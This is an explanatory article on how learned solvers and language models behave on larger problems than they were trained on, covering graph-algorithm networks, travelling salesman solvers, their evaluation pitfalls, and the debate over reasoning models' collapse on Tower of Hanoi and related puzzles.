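A single error can do great damage. In a shortest-path problem, the output for each node is its predecessor on the path from the source. A wrong predecessor can cut off that node and every node whose path runs through it. Schutz and colleagues therefore measured how often the entire answer for a 64-node graph was correct. For two algorithms with respectable scores per node, the results were poor:

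| Algorithm | Per node, Triplet-GMPNN | Whole graph, closely related network | Whole graph predicted by pⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford (shortest paths from one node) | 97.4% | 12.4% | 18% |
| Prim's algorithm (cheapest tree joining all nodes) | 87.6% | 2.6% | 0.02% |

The first two columns come from separately trained networks, so the prediction need not match closely. For Prim's algorithm, the prediction is about 100 times too low, likely because the errors cluster in some graphs. An estimate from accuracy per node is useful as a warning, but it can't replace counting the correct graphs.

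The gap between the share of labels that are right and the share of graphs solved completely is wider still when the output has a label for every pair of nodes. For Floyd–Warshall, a 64-node graph has 4,096 labels, so FloydNet's 96.2% accuracy leaves about 156 wrong in an average graph. Yu and colleagues also tested FloydNet at 160 nodes, where it got 99.3% of labels right for Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and 97.6% for the minimum spanning tree. If errors were independent, it would get every label right in about a third of the graphs for Dijkstra's algorithm and 2% for the minimum spanning tree.

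Whole-graph scores can also be too strict. Many graphs have several correct breadth-first search trees, and CLRS-30 accepts only the one that follows from the numbering of the nodes. Schutz and colleagues accept any correct tree. When they sampled 100 answers for one graph from their own network, all 100 were correct and no two were the same.

GNARL trains a network to choose one node or edge at a time while ordinary code carries out the update. It solved every 64-node graph for breadth-first and depth-first search, 93.6% for Bellman–Ford and 59.0% for Prim's algorithm. In the Bellman–Ford and Prim tests, the run ended as soon as the answer was correct or when it reached a step limit, so the network did not have to recognise a correct answer. A user without the solution would not know when to stop. Another method from 2025, DNAR, solved all the graphs for both searches and for Prim's algorithm.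 It restricts the network to discrete states and closely mirrors the operations of classical algorithms, so the network has much less to learn.

### Attention among more candidates

Many algorithms repeatedly select one item from a set, such as the nearest unvisited node. A network with attention has to do this through *softmax*, which converts scores into weights that add up to 1. An item with score s gets the weight e^s divided by the sum of the same expression over all items. If the right item leads by 5 and the n − 1 others have equal scores, its weight is

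e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1).

Since e⁵ is about 148, fifteen competitors hardly matter, but 1,599 of them together outweigh the right item.

| Number of items | Weight with a lead of 5 | Weight with a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 70% | 99.7% |
| 1,600 | 8% | 93% |

At 1,600 items, the output is mostly an average of the wrong items, although the right item still has by far the highest score. In *Softmax Is Not Enough* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved that when scores have a fixed range, attention must spread out as the number of items grows, however well the network has learned to pick the largest item among a few. A larger lead in score only postpones this. An item that leads all the others by 10 gets a weight of only 50% at about 22,000 items.

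They propose dividing all the scores by a *temperature* below 1 when the weights are too spread out. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every lead, which changes the values in the middle column of the table to those in the right-hand column. This can be done after training, but they regard it as an ad hoc fix. It sharpens whatever ranking the network has produced, so if a wrong item leads, that item gets more weight. To keep the leading item's weight at 91%, its lead would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of items, from 5 at 16 items to 9.7 at 1,600.

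Taking the maximum instead of a weighted average avoids dilution, and many algorithm-executing networks do this when they combine messages from neighbours. But a maximum can't be used for counting. A softmax average can't either when the items are identical, as Yu and colleagues note, because extra copies leave it unchanged. Sums can be used for counting, but they grow with the number of neighbours. The best choice therefore depends on the algorithm.

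Dilution doesn't always make the answer wrong. FloydNet applies softmax to all possible intermediate nodes, and it still predicted 99.3% of labels correctly for Dijkstra's algorithm on graphs ten times the training size. This may be because later layers need only enough of the right item's signal to recognise it.

### Floods

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, found that a network trained to run breadth-first search can fail in a way that no test on training-sized graphs could reveal. Their network keeps a memory vector for each node and updates it at every step. At first it marks nodes as reached at exactly the right step, but then, within a step or two, it can mark all the remaining nodes as reached, long before the search would reach them all. They call this a *premature flood*.

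They trained the network with 23 seeds on 6,000 random graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested it on chains of 32 or 64 tightly connected groups of 16 nodes. Six of the 23 networks flooded, although all six had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. Those graphs rarely required long searches, since 99% of them had a *depth* (the distance from the starting node to the farthest one) of at most five steps.

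Depth alone did not cause these floods, since all 23 networks were perfect on mazes up to 403 steps deep. Nodes have about two neighbours in the mazes and about 15 in the chains, and the network received each node's number of neighbours, divided by 8, as an input. When the researchers artificially raised this input, the floods came sooner. One network flooded after 48 steps at a value of 1.6, after 16 steps at 1.9 and after 2 steps at 3.0. The training graphs rarely contained values this high.

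The network might instead have been counting steps and flooding after a certain number. To check, the researchers held the degree input at an ordinary value for the first steps and then restored the true one. A network that counted steps would still flood at the same step, whereas one whose memory drifts only under unusual inputs would flood later by the number of steps the input was held. Three of the six networks behaved like the drifting memory, three were in between, and none behaved like a counter. Clearing the memory every four steps, while keeping the list of reached nodes, repaired five of the six.

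Changing the training had very different effects, depending on the rest of the design:

| Training | Seeds perfect on the deep, dense chains |
|---|---|
| Standard | 17 of 23 |
| Without the degree input | 23 of 23 |
| No learning signal passed back between steps | 23 of 23 |
| Random starting memory | 22 of 23 |
| Without the degree input, neighbours summed instead of averaged | 8 of 23 |

Adding just 200 dense graphs to the training set also removed every failure, as did holding the degree input at an ordinary value during testing. Using sums made the problem worse, perhaps because sums also grow with the number of neighbours. The evidence for blocking the learning signal is weaker than it looks. The difference, 23 against 17, is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031) but not after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.16), and blocking the signal did not fix the version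 with sums.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also examined two of the standard networks for SALSA-CLRS, a larger successor to CLRS-30. Some seeds flooded at a fixed step on both sparse and dense graphs, though these networks receive no degree input. One was correct up to step 17 and flooded from step 18. This abrupt failure depends on search depth, so a plot against the number of nodes could easily miss it. In the benchmark's ordinary random graphs, the average depth rises only from 2.6 at 16 nodes to 4.1 at 800. In another kind of graph, a triangulation of points in the plane, the average depth at 800 nodes is 17.

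A useful score for such failures is the *exact-timing radius*, the greatest distance up to which at least 95% of nodes are marked at the right step. In a flooding network, this radius stops growing as the graphs get deeper. A score based on the final set of reached nodes would miss the problem, because that set is complete after a flood. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend comparing the range of every input, sum and average in the test graphs with its range in training. That check would have revealed the floods caused by the degree input, but only a test on deep graphs also catches floods that begin at a fixed step.

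### Enough steps for a larger problem

In a message-passing network, information travels along one edge per step. In five steps, information from a source six edges away can't reach a node, whatever the network's weights. The number of steps therefore has to grow with the distance information has to travel, and a network that always uses the same number can fail on a larger graph just because it stops too soon.

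FloydNet without hints has a fixed number of layers, but it avoids this limit by letting the routes it considers double in length with each layer. Six layers are enough for a route of 64 edges. This requires extra work within each layer, and that work grows with the cube of the number of nodes. An instance with 64 nodes takes about 64 times as much of this work as one with 16, and an instance with 160 nodes takes about 1,000 times as much.

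The step limit also affects how to interpret scores on mazes. A network trained on 30-by-30 mazes solved 81% of 90-by-90 mazes and 47% of 120-by-120 mazes, which have 1.8 times as many cells. If the risk of a mistake were the same for every cell, the score would fall only to 69%, so the additional cells don't explain the whole drop. The network may have become less accurate, or the step limit may have been high enough for the 90-by-90 mazes but too low for the 120-by-120 ones.

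Running each size with several step limits helps tell these apart. If doubling the limit at side 120 raises the score, the original limit was too low. If the score falls, the network is spoiling solutions it had already found, a problem that Bansal and colleagues named *overthinking* in 2022. If the score doesn't change, the cause is something other than the step limit. A user with a new maze doesn't know in advance which limit will work, so reporting only the best limit for each size would hide the problem of choosing one.

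Most results on executing algorithms don't test whether a network can stop at the right step. The standard networks for SALSA-CLRS run for exactly as many steps as the real algorithm takes on the test instance, and the perfect scores on mazes 403 steps deep also relied on the reference number of steps. These results show that the learned update can stay accurate for hundreds of steps, but a network used on its own would also need a rule for stopping. That rule needs to be tested separately on larger instances, because one that works when the search takes five steps may stop too early, or never, when it takes 400.

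## Delivery routes and the travelling salesman

In the *travelling salesman problem*, the input is a set of points on a map, called cities, and the task is to find the shortest tour that visits each city once and returns to the start. A problem's size is its number of cities, n. Most experiments scatter the cities at random in a square with sides of length 1.

A tour, unlike a sum, can be nearly right, so researchers score it by its *optimality gap*, the percentage by which it is longer than a reference solution. If the reference tour has length 23.12 and the network's tour has length 24.30, the gap is 1.18 / 23.12, or 5.1%. Errors don't compound with problem size in this score as they do in exact match. If a network makes a poor choice at one city in twenty, and each poor choice adds the same fraction of the reference tour's average leg, the gap is the same on 10,000 cities as on 100. A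 gap that grows with the number of cities therefore probably means that the network's choices have become worse.

*Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways for a network to build a tour. Both begin by turning each city into a vector that also reflects its surroundings. One kind of network then starts at a random city and picks the rest one at a time. At each step it scores every unvisited city by comparing the city's vector with a summary of the tour so far, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Greedy* decoding always takes the most probable city, while *beam search* keeps many promising partial tours and returns the best. The other kind of network scores all pairs of cities at once by how likely the optimal tour is to join them. This grid of scores is called a *heatmap*, and ordinary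 code builds a tour from it. In both cases the software rules out cities already visited, so the tour is always valid, though it may be long.

### Trained on 50 cities, tested on 200

Joshi and colleagues trained identical networks by reinforcement learning, which rewards short tours and needs no known solutions. They trained each network on 12.8 million instances, which took about 500 hours for 200-city instances and 16 hours for instances of 20 to 50 cities. The network trained on the smaller instances did better than the other on new 200-city instances, which had four times as many cities as the largest it had trained on. It improved further after some extra training on 200-city instances.

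A simple rule called *furthest insertion* beat all of these networks. It starts with a small loop, then repeatedly takes the city farthest from the loop and inserts it between two neighbours. The rule isn't learned, so it has no training range. Because it found shorter tours on the same instances, the difficulty of large instances can't fully explain the networks' gaps. In another experiment, however, a network that learned by copying optimal tours of 100 cities beat the rule at 200. Joshi and colleagues attributed the first result to their limited computing budget and expected learned solvers to improve.

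Joshi and colleagues' main complaint was that earlier work usually trained and tested networks at one small size, such as 20, 50 or 100 cities. They tested every network at 20 sizes from 10 to 200 cities, with 1,280 instances of each. This revealed two weaknesses that testing only at the training size would have missed. The network trained on 20 cities failed on large instances, and the one trained on 100 did badly on very small ones, much like the string-editing networks that failed on strings shorter than those in training.

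Testing only on problems of the training size can also hide the effect of design choices. Within the training range of 20 to 50 cities, a network that summed the messages from neighbouring cities did as well as one that took their maximum. On larger instances, the network that summed them did worse than one that ignored neighbours.

### Training at the target size without known tours

Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026), in *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, work with problems of up to 10,000 cities. Their solver, ResizeCO, begins as a *diffusion model*. During training, the software hides a random share of the connections in optimal tours of small instances, and the model learns to fill them in. To solve a new instance, the model starts with every connection hidden.

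Training the model the same way on 10,000-city instances would require thousands of near-optimal tours of that size, which are slow to compute. ResizeCO instead continues training with reinforcement learning on large, unsolved instances. The model produces a heatmap, and the software draws a group of 8 to 64 tours from it, walking from city to city and favouring likely connections. It shortens each tour a little with *2-opt*, which removes two connections and rejoins the pieces the other way round if that is shorter. It then compares each tour with the group's average length and adjusts the model to make the choices in the shorter tours more likely. This training requires only the lengths of these tours, not the best possible length.

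In *Boosting Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Large-Scale Vehicle Routing Problems*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) address the shortage of solved examples in another way. Their network rebuilds sections of its own tours, keeps the shorter version of each section and trains on the improved tours.

After such training, 10,000 cities is inside the model's training range. Its score there is useful to someone who knows the target size in advance and can afford to train for it, but it doesn't show how a model behaves above its training maximum. For that, one needs the version of ResizeCO that skips the second stage:

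| Training and test sizes | Full ResizeCO | Without training at the test size | Without first training on small instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 → 500 cities | 0.329% | 2.71% | 2.29% |
| 100 → 1,000 cities | 0.813% | 3.23% | 2.67% |
| 500 → 1,000 cities | 0.208% | 0.774% | 2.75% |

Only the middle column of gaps measures size generalisation. The right-hand column is consistent with the earlier finding that it is inefficient to start training directly on large instances.

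### Gaps at 1,000 and 10,000 cities

Davidovitch and colleagues compare ResizeCO with three other diffusion solvers, GenSCO, MaskCO and DIFUSCO, which they ran unchanged on the larger instances. LKH-3, shown here at its fastest setting, is a solver with no learned parts.

| Solver | Trained on 500, tested on 1,000 | Trained on 1,000, tested on 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GenSCO | 0.245% | 24.97% |
| MaskCO | 0.662% | 5.26% |
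| DIFUSCO | 2.27% | 3.18% |
| ResizeCO, adapted to the test size | 0.208% | 2.05% |
| LKH-3 (no training) | 0.139% | 0.085% |

It is tempting to read GenSCO's row as one curve, on which the gap grows a hundredfold between 1,000 and 10,000 cities. But the two figures come from different models, and the extrapolation factor is 2 in one case and 10 in the other. To see the effect of size, one has to follow a single trained model. These models all trained on 100 cities:

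| Solver | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSCO | 3.88% | 7.99% | 388.91% |
| MaskCO | 3.99% | 8.10% | 362.30% |
| BQ-NCO (builds the tour city by city) | 1.19% | 2.29% | 24.00% |
| DIFUSCO | 3.27% | 4.19% | 6.75% |

GenSCO does fail at 10,000 cities. The model trained on 500 cities had a gap of 0.245% at 1,000 cities and 65.46% at 10,000. The solvers are also much harder to tell apart on small problems. The gaps of GenSCO and DIFUSCO differ by less than one percentage point at 500 cities, but by a factor of more than 50 at 10,000.

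The extrapolation factor alone doesn't predict the gap. Going from 100 to 1,000 cities and from 1,000 to 10,000 are both tenfold increases, yet GenSCO's gap rises from 8% in the first case to 25% in the second, while MaskCO's falls from 8.1% to 5.3%. These figures also don't show whether GenSCO worsens suddenly or gradually, because there is no test size between 1,000 and 10,000.

LKH-3 still finds the shortest tours at 10,000 cities. It took 5.6 minutes to solve the test set, compared with 34 seconds for ResizeCO, but ResizeCO ran on a GPU and LKH-3 ran on a single CPU core.

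### When the reference solution gets weaker

All these gaps depend on the reference tours. For up to 1,000 cities, these tours come from Concorde, a solver that proves its tours optimal. Concorde can solve some much larger instances, but this takes too much computation to be practical for a whole test set. The University of Waterloo reports that the final stage of solving one instance of 15,112 cities ran on a network of 110 processors, and according to Joshi and colleagues, an instance of 109,399 cities took seven and a half months. At 10,000 cities, the references are therefore the best tours that LKH-3 found in long runs, with no proof that they are optimal.

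Not all of the reference tours are optimal. When Davidovitch and colleagues reran LKH-3 at a moderate setting, for under eight minutes, its average gap to the reference tours was −0.023%, so it must have found a shorter tour than the reference in at least one case.

The problem is larger in *capacitated vehicle routing*, where vans with limited space deliver to customers from a depot, because the reference solutions at every size come from a heuristic, HGS. It ran for about three hours per instance at 1,000 customers and four hours at 10,000, so the time per customer fell from 11 seconds to 1.4. ResizeCO, trained on 1,000 customers and adapted to 10,000, had a gap of −0.096%, meaning its routes were slightly shorter than those HGS found. It took only 50 minutes for all 128 instances, which is impressive. A version that started from 500 customers and chose the best of 32 attempts reached −0.259%.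 Both versions beat four hours of HGS, but these gaps don't measure how far ResizeCO or HGS is from the optimum.

A reference that weakens with size can hide a drop-off. If the reference is longer than the optimum by a fraction r, and the measured gap is g, the true gap is

(1 + g)(1 + r) − 1.

Suppose a solver's tours are always 3% longer than the optimum. With optimal reference tours at 1,000 cities, its measured gap is 3%. If the reference tours at 10,000 cities are 2% longer than the optimum, its measured gap is 1.03 / 1.02 − 1, or about 1%, and the solver seems to improve on larger instances. A solver whose true gap rose from 3% to 5% would seem to perform about equally well at both sizes.

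HGS itself appears to improve in this way. At a quick setting, its gap falls from 2.44% at 1,000 customers to 0.846% at 10,000. One likely reason is that the reference runs were given about 4,900 times as much time as the quick runs at 1,000 customers, but only about 230 times as much at 10,000.

Comparisons between solvers on the same instances are much safer, because a poor reference solution shifts all their gaps by nearly the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

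### Checking a reference length

For random cities, there is an independent check. Spread ten times as many cities over the same area and the optimal tour becomes only about three times as long, because neighbouring cities are closer together. For large n its length is close to

0.7124 · √(n · area).

With 10,000 addresses scattered evenly over a square of 20 by 20 kilometres, that gives 0.7124 × √4,000,000, or about 1,425 kilometres.

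A classical theorem guarantees that such a constant exists, but its exact value is unknown. *A new upper bound for the Euclidean TSP constant* (Yu and Carlsson, 2023) proves that it is below 0.90304 and cites 0.625 as the best proven lower bound. *Asymptotic experimental analysis for the Held-Karp traveling salesman bound* (Johnson, McGeoch and Rothberg, 1996) estimates it from large computations as 0.7124, with an uncertainty of 0.0002. People had previously used 0.749 or 0.765, which make tours that are 5% or 7% too long, respectively, look optimal. Johnson and colleagues concluded that many claims of good performance rested on this mistake.

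The simple formula is too low for small n, because cities near the edge of the square have neighbours on only one side. *The random link approximation for the Euclidean traveling salesman problem* avoids this by joining opposite edges of the square, so that a path leaving on the right comes back in on the left. For an ordinary square, the University of Waterloo's *Data for TSP Constant* gives a correction. It fits the optimal length divided by √n, over sizes from 100 to 1,000, as 0.7120 + 0.588/√n + 0.569/n. Applied to the reference tours in the ResizeCO comparison, the two formulas give:

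| Cities | Average reference length | Simple formula | With edge correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.55 | 15.93 | 16.54 |
| 1,000 | 23.12 | 22.53 | 23.12 |
| 10,000 | 71.83 | 71.24 | 71.80 |

The reference tours at 500 cities are proven optimal, but they are 4% longer than the simple formula predicts. With the correction, the formula matches the references to within 0.1% at all three sizes. So the 10,000-city references are good, and they don't explain GenSCO's 25% gap.

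The check has limited precision, partly because the test set has only 16 instances of 10,000 cities. In data from the University of Waterloo, a close lower bound on the tour length varies by about 0.27% from one random instance of that size to another, so an average over 16 is uncertain by about 0.07%. The check also assumes that the correction holds at ten times the largest size used to fit it. It would reveal reference tours that were on average 1% too long, but not an error of 0.1%. The constant applies only to cities spread evenly at random, so the check can't be used on reference solutions for real road maps or for vehicle routing.

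A more precise check uses the *Held–Karp bound*, a length that no tour of a given instance can be shorter than. It comes from solving an easier problem in which a tour may use fractions of connections. The optimal length lies between this bound and the length of the best known tour. Johnson and colleagues found that on many kinds of random instances the optimal tour is on average less than 0.8% longer than the bound, and they could compute the bound exactly for 30,000 cities. Because each instance has its own bound, chance differences between instances largely cancel. For 1,000 cities on a square whose opposite edges are joined, optimal lengths vary by 0.83% between instances, but the percentage by which they exceed the bound varies by only 0.10 percentage points.

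### Only the instances that a solver finished

A researcher who insists on proven optima might run an exact solver for up to a day on each instance and keep only the instances it solves. That would keep nearly all the small instances but perhaps only a few of the large ones, and those few would not be a random sample of the large instances.

Solving time varies enormously even among instances of the same size. A 200-city instance from a specially constructed family offered by the University of Bonn takes Concorde over a million times as long as ordinary benchmark instances of about that size. Random instances vary far less, but a time limit still favours those that the exact solver can solve quickly.

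Suppose half the instances at every size are easy for an exact solver and half are hard, and a network's gap is 2% on the easy ones and 6% on the hard ones. If the solver finishes every instance at 500 cities, the network's average gap is 4%. If it finishes only the easy half at 5,000 cities, the average over solved instances is 2%, and the network seems to have improved with size even though its gap on each kind of instance is the same. The bias could be smaller, or even reversed, because instances that are easy for an exact solver may not be easy for a network.

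One remedy is to keep the unsolved instances and score them against the best tour known. IRIDIA's *On the Empirical Scaling of Running Time for Finding Optimal Solutions* does this in its published test sets, which hold 1,000 instances at each size up to 2,000 cities and 100 at each larger size. This brings back the problem of weak references, but the Held–Karp bound can limit it. Researchers can also compare how far the network's tours exceed that bound on solved and unsolved instances. If the gaps differ clearly, the solved instances aren't representative of instances of that size.

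### Local search after the network

The published gaps are usually for a network combined with *local search*, which improves the network's tour before it is measured. Local search is powerful on its own. According to slides from NISS, a statistics institute, the Lin–Kernighan method, an ancestor of LKH-3, comes within 1.5% of the optimum on a million cities in three minutes. A network's own tours could therefore get much worse as problems grow, while the improved tours hardly change. Joshi and colleagues kept their search small for this reason.

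Davidovitch and colleagues saw the same effect during training. If 2-opt runs for too long on a group of tours, it turns them all into the same tour, and their lengths can't be used to tell which of the network's choices were better. Davidovitch and colleagues therefore stop 2-opt early. In a final test, however, it runs until it finds no further improvement, which makes the gap less informative about the network. Running time can hint at how good the network's own tours were. Without training at the test size, ResizeCO took 5.6 seconds instead of 2.6 on the 500-city test set, probably because its worse tours needed more repair.

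The amount of search can determine whether a drop-off appears. MaskCO trained on routes with 500 customers had a gap of 45.15% at 10,000 customers when it built and repaired each route once. When it repeated the cycle ten times, hiding part of the route, rebuilding it and repairing it again, the gap was 0.686%. Someone who saw only the second figure would conclude that the model handled a twentyfold increase in size almost perfectly. The network takes part in every cycle, so it may account for some of the improvement, but its routes were poor before the extra cycles. More cycles don't always help much. GenSCO's gap on 10,000 cities fell only from 24.97% to 24.38% after ten cycles.

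Too little repair can also exaggerate the drop in performance on larger problems. In the travelling salesman tests, GenSCO and MaskCO could make at most 1,000 2-opt moves per cycle at both 1,000 and 10,000 cities. This allowed one move per city at the smaller size but only one per ten cities at the larger, so part of their decline may come from the limit rather than the networks. As with the step limits for mazes, testing several limits at each size would show how much of the decline the limit causes.

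In other systems the network hardly extrapolates, even though the whole solver does. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that cuts a large map into pieces with as many cities as the training instances, then merges the heatmaps before searching for a tour. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the network in *RsGCN* on at most 100 cities and ran it on 10,000, but they rescaled each city's surroundings to resemble those in training and followed the network with a strong search. They also cite a study in which a widely used search did better without the networks' heatmaps.

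That study suggests comparing any solver of this kind with a control that runs the same search for the same time but replaces the network with a simple stand-in, such as a heatmap that favours short connections. The gap of the network's own greedy tour before any repair is also useful. If that gap rises from 5% at 1,000 cities to 30% at 10,000 while the final gap stays at 2%, the search is compensating for a decline in the network. If the stand-in also ends at 2%, the network contributes nothing measurable at that size.

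## Puzzles of growing size given to language models

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the training sizes or could look them up. The companies behind the leading language models don't publish their training data, so outsiders don't know the largest puzzle such a model was trained on. They can enlarge a puzzle until the model fails, but they can't calculate an extrapolation factor or tell whether the failure begins just above the training maximum.

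In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave language models four kinds of puzzle in growing sizes. The Apple team was mainly interested in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and the team concluded that these models lack a general ability to solve such problems. The paper set off a dispute, much of it about how to test models on problems of increasing size.

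### Four puzzles and one scoring rule

In the *Tower of Hanoi*, n disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one top disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Checker Jumping*, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty square between them, and must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. In *River Crossing*, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In *Blocks World*, the player must rearrange n stacked blocks into a new set of stacks.

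| Puzzle | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7–8 disks (127–255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Roughly proportional to n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to n | About 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator replayed the moves. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, but it didn't have to be the shortest solution.

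### Why n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves

When the largest disk moves, the other n − 1 disks can't be on top of it or on the peg where it lands, so they must all be on the remaining peg. The player therefore has to move n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2·M(n − 1) + 1.

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, four take 15 and five take 31. Each move count is one less than a power of two.

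The shortest solution for 12 disks starts with the complete 1,023-move solution for 10. Moving 12 disks begins with moving the 11 smaller ones to the middle peg, which begins with moving the 10 smallest to the third peg.

### The collapse at seven or eight disks

With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks and near zero at eight. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 18.2% at eight disks and collapsed at nine. (A score of 18.2% is impossible with 25 scored answers, but the team discarded answers in the wrong format, and 4 right out of 22 would fit.) The reasoning models clearly beat their counterparts without reasoning on medium-sized puzzles. On the smallest puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, and on the largest both kinds failed. Near the size at which they collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less before answering, although they had plenty of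 tokens left.

Compounding errors alone don't explain such a steep fall. Suppose Claude solved 24 of 25 five-disk puzzles (96%). If its accuracy per move stayed the same, it would still solve about 71% of the eight-disk puzzles.

With 8 disks, Claude's first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 (the paper gives both figures), and with 10 disks around move 100 of 1,023. With 12 disks, it came before move 50. But the shortest solutions for 10 and 12 disks have the same first 1,023 moves. If Claude was following the shortest solution, it failed on moves that it got right in the 10-disk puzzle, so those moves can't have been too hard for it. Perhaps written-out solutions for 12 disks are rarer in the training data, or perhaps Claude prepared longer answers less carefully. It is hard to tell which without the training data.

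### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment from the same month written mostly by Claude Opus. One objection is that the answers were too long to write down. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit of 64,000, while one for 13 disks takes 82,000 and doesn't. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the sizes above 12. Lawsen concedes, however, that the collapse came well before the limit, since a solution for 8 disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks, wrongly assuming that models write out the whole list of moves again after every move.

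Lawsen then argues that the models can work out the pattern but stop because the answer would be long. In one published transcript, a model broke off its list of moves with a remark to that effect. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first error comes long before the end. This is a good reply because a list that merely stops early contains no illegal moves, but a model might still cut its reasoning short and then write a list with errors. Counting incomplete answers and illegal moves separately at each puzzle size would help to settle this.

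Another objection is that language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so small errors compound over a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues therefore reran DeepSeek-R1, always taking the most probable token. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, one fewer than before.

The objection to River Crossing is the most serious. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original tests included such instances and scored every answer to them as a failure. Even a perfect solver's score would therefore drop to zero at six pairs. Running a conventional search program on every instance beforehand prevents this mistake. Shojaee and colleagues now report results only up to five pairs. They explain that larger groups need a four-person boat, which changes the puzzle, but they don't say that the earlier instances were impossible.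 Their main result for this puzzle still holds, because most models already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The remaining sizes still aren't quite comparable, because the boat holds two people for up to three pairs and three for four or five.

Lawsen points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution, although the simulator also accepted longer ones. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves. The objections about limits and impossible instances don't apply to Checker Jumping, where models failed on puzzles with 24-move solutions.

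Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to see whether a model can carry out the steps itself, and that the standard program is probably in the training data. Asking for the program makes sense for someone who needs the moves, but the program is the same for 3 disks as for 15, so writing it doesn't test how a model handles longer chains of steps.

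### Disks, moves or search

The Tower of Hanoi also shows how much the shape of a curve depends on how size is measured. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, whatever the size of the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

When accuracy is plotted against the number of disks, it holds up at first, then drops by 20 to 25 points with each of the next few disks and ends near zero, which looks like a collapse. The same scores plotted against the number of moves, n, lie on the smooth curve pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each move right. This curve falls fastest at the beginning. If the error rate per move, ε, is small and constant, the plot against disks is always steepest where the number of moves reaches 1/ε. A lower error rate shifts this steep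 section to the right but does not remove it.

The number of moves is therefore the better measure for detecting a change in accuracy per step within this puzzle, but a poor one for comparing puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi instances that took around 100 moves, but failed on River Crossing instances that took 11. Lawsen attributes this to how much search each puzzle needs. The Tower of Hanoi needs almost none, because the player can alternate between moving the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only other legal move. In River Crossing, several boatloads may look fine but lead to a dead end later. Shojaee and colleagues suggest instead that the web contains few solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles, which also fits the scores.

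*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much search a problem requires. The models received a shuffled list of one-way connections between numbered nodes and had to find a path from a start to a goal. The *lookahead* of a problem is the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to tell which first step is correct. If the connections form a single chain, the lookahead is 1 regardless of the chain's length, because there is only one possible first step.

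By this measure, an older benchmark with large graphs is easy, because its average lookahead is below 2. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini found 96% and 99% of its paths. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start, ten graphs for each combination. Every model's accuracy dropped abruptly as the lookahead grew. The reasoning models could handle larger lookaheads than the others but mostly failed by a lookahead of 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. They rarely reached their output limits and tended to write less at larger lookaheads.

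The models struggled with more than search. They also failed on long chains, where there is nothing to choose, but all of them were nearly perfect when the connections were listed in the order of the path. As with the columns of a long sum, the hard part was finding the right item. Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning for 20 instances in which it had wrongly reported that no path existed, and in 15 of them it had overlooked a listed connection partway along the path. A larger lookahead or more branches also make the list longer, so the curve against lookahead mixes the effect of harder search with that of a longer list. Adding irrelevant connections while keeping the lookahead fixed would separate the two.

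### How rare the hardest instances are

The practical importance of such a drop depends on how often large instances occur. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated lookaheads in several real collections of linked data. In a large graph of encyclopedic facts, and in a pool of 24 other graph datasets, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. They conclude that most real instances are within the reach of reasoning models, but that a long tail is not. However, these percentiles are based on pairs of nodes, and people don't ask about random pairs. For example, few people would ever ask how many asteroids were found between two others, a question from the paper that requires 177 steps.

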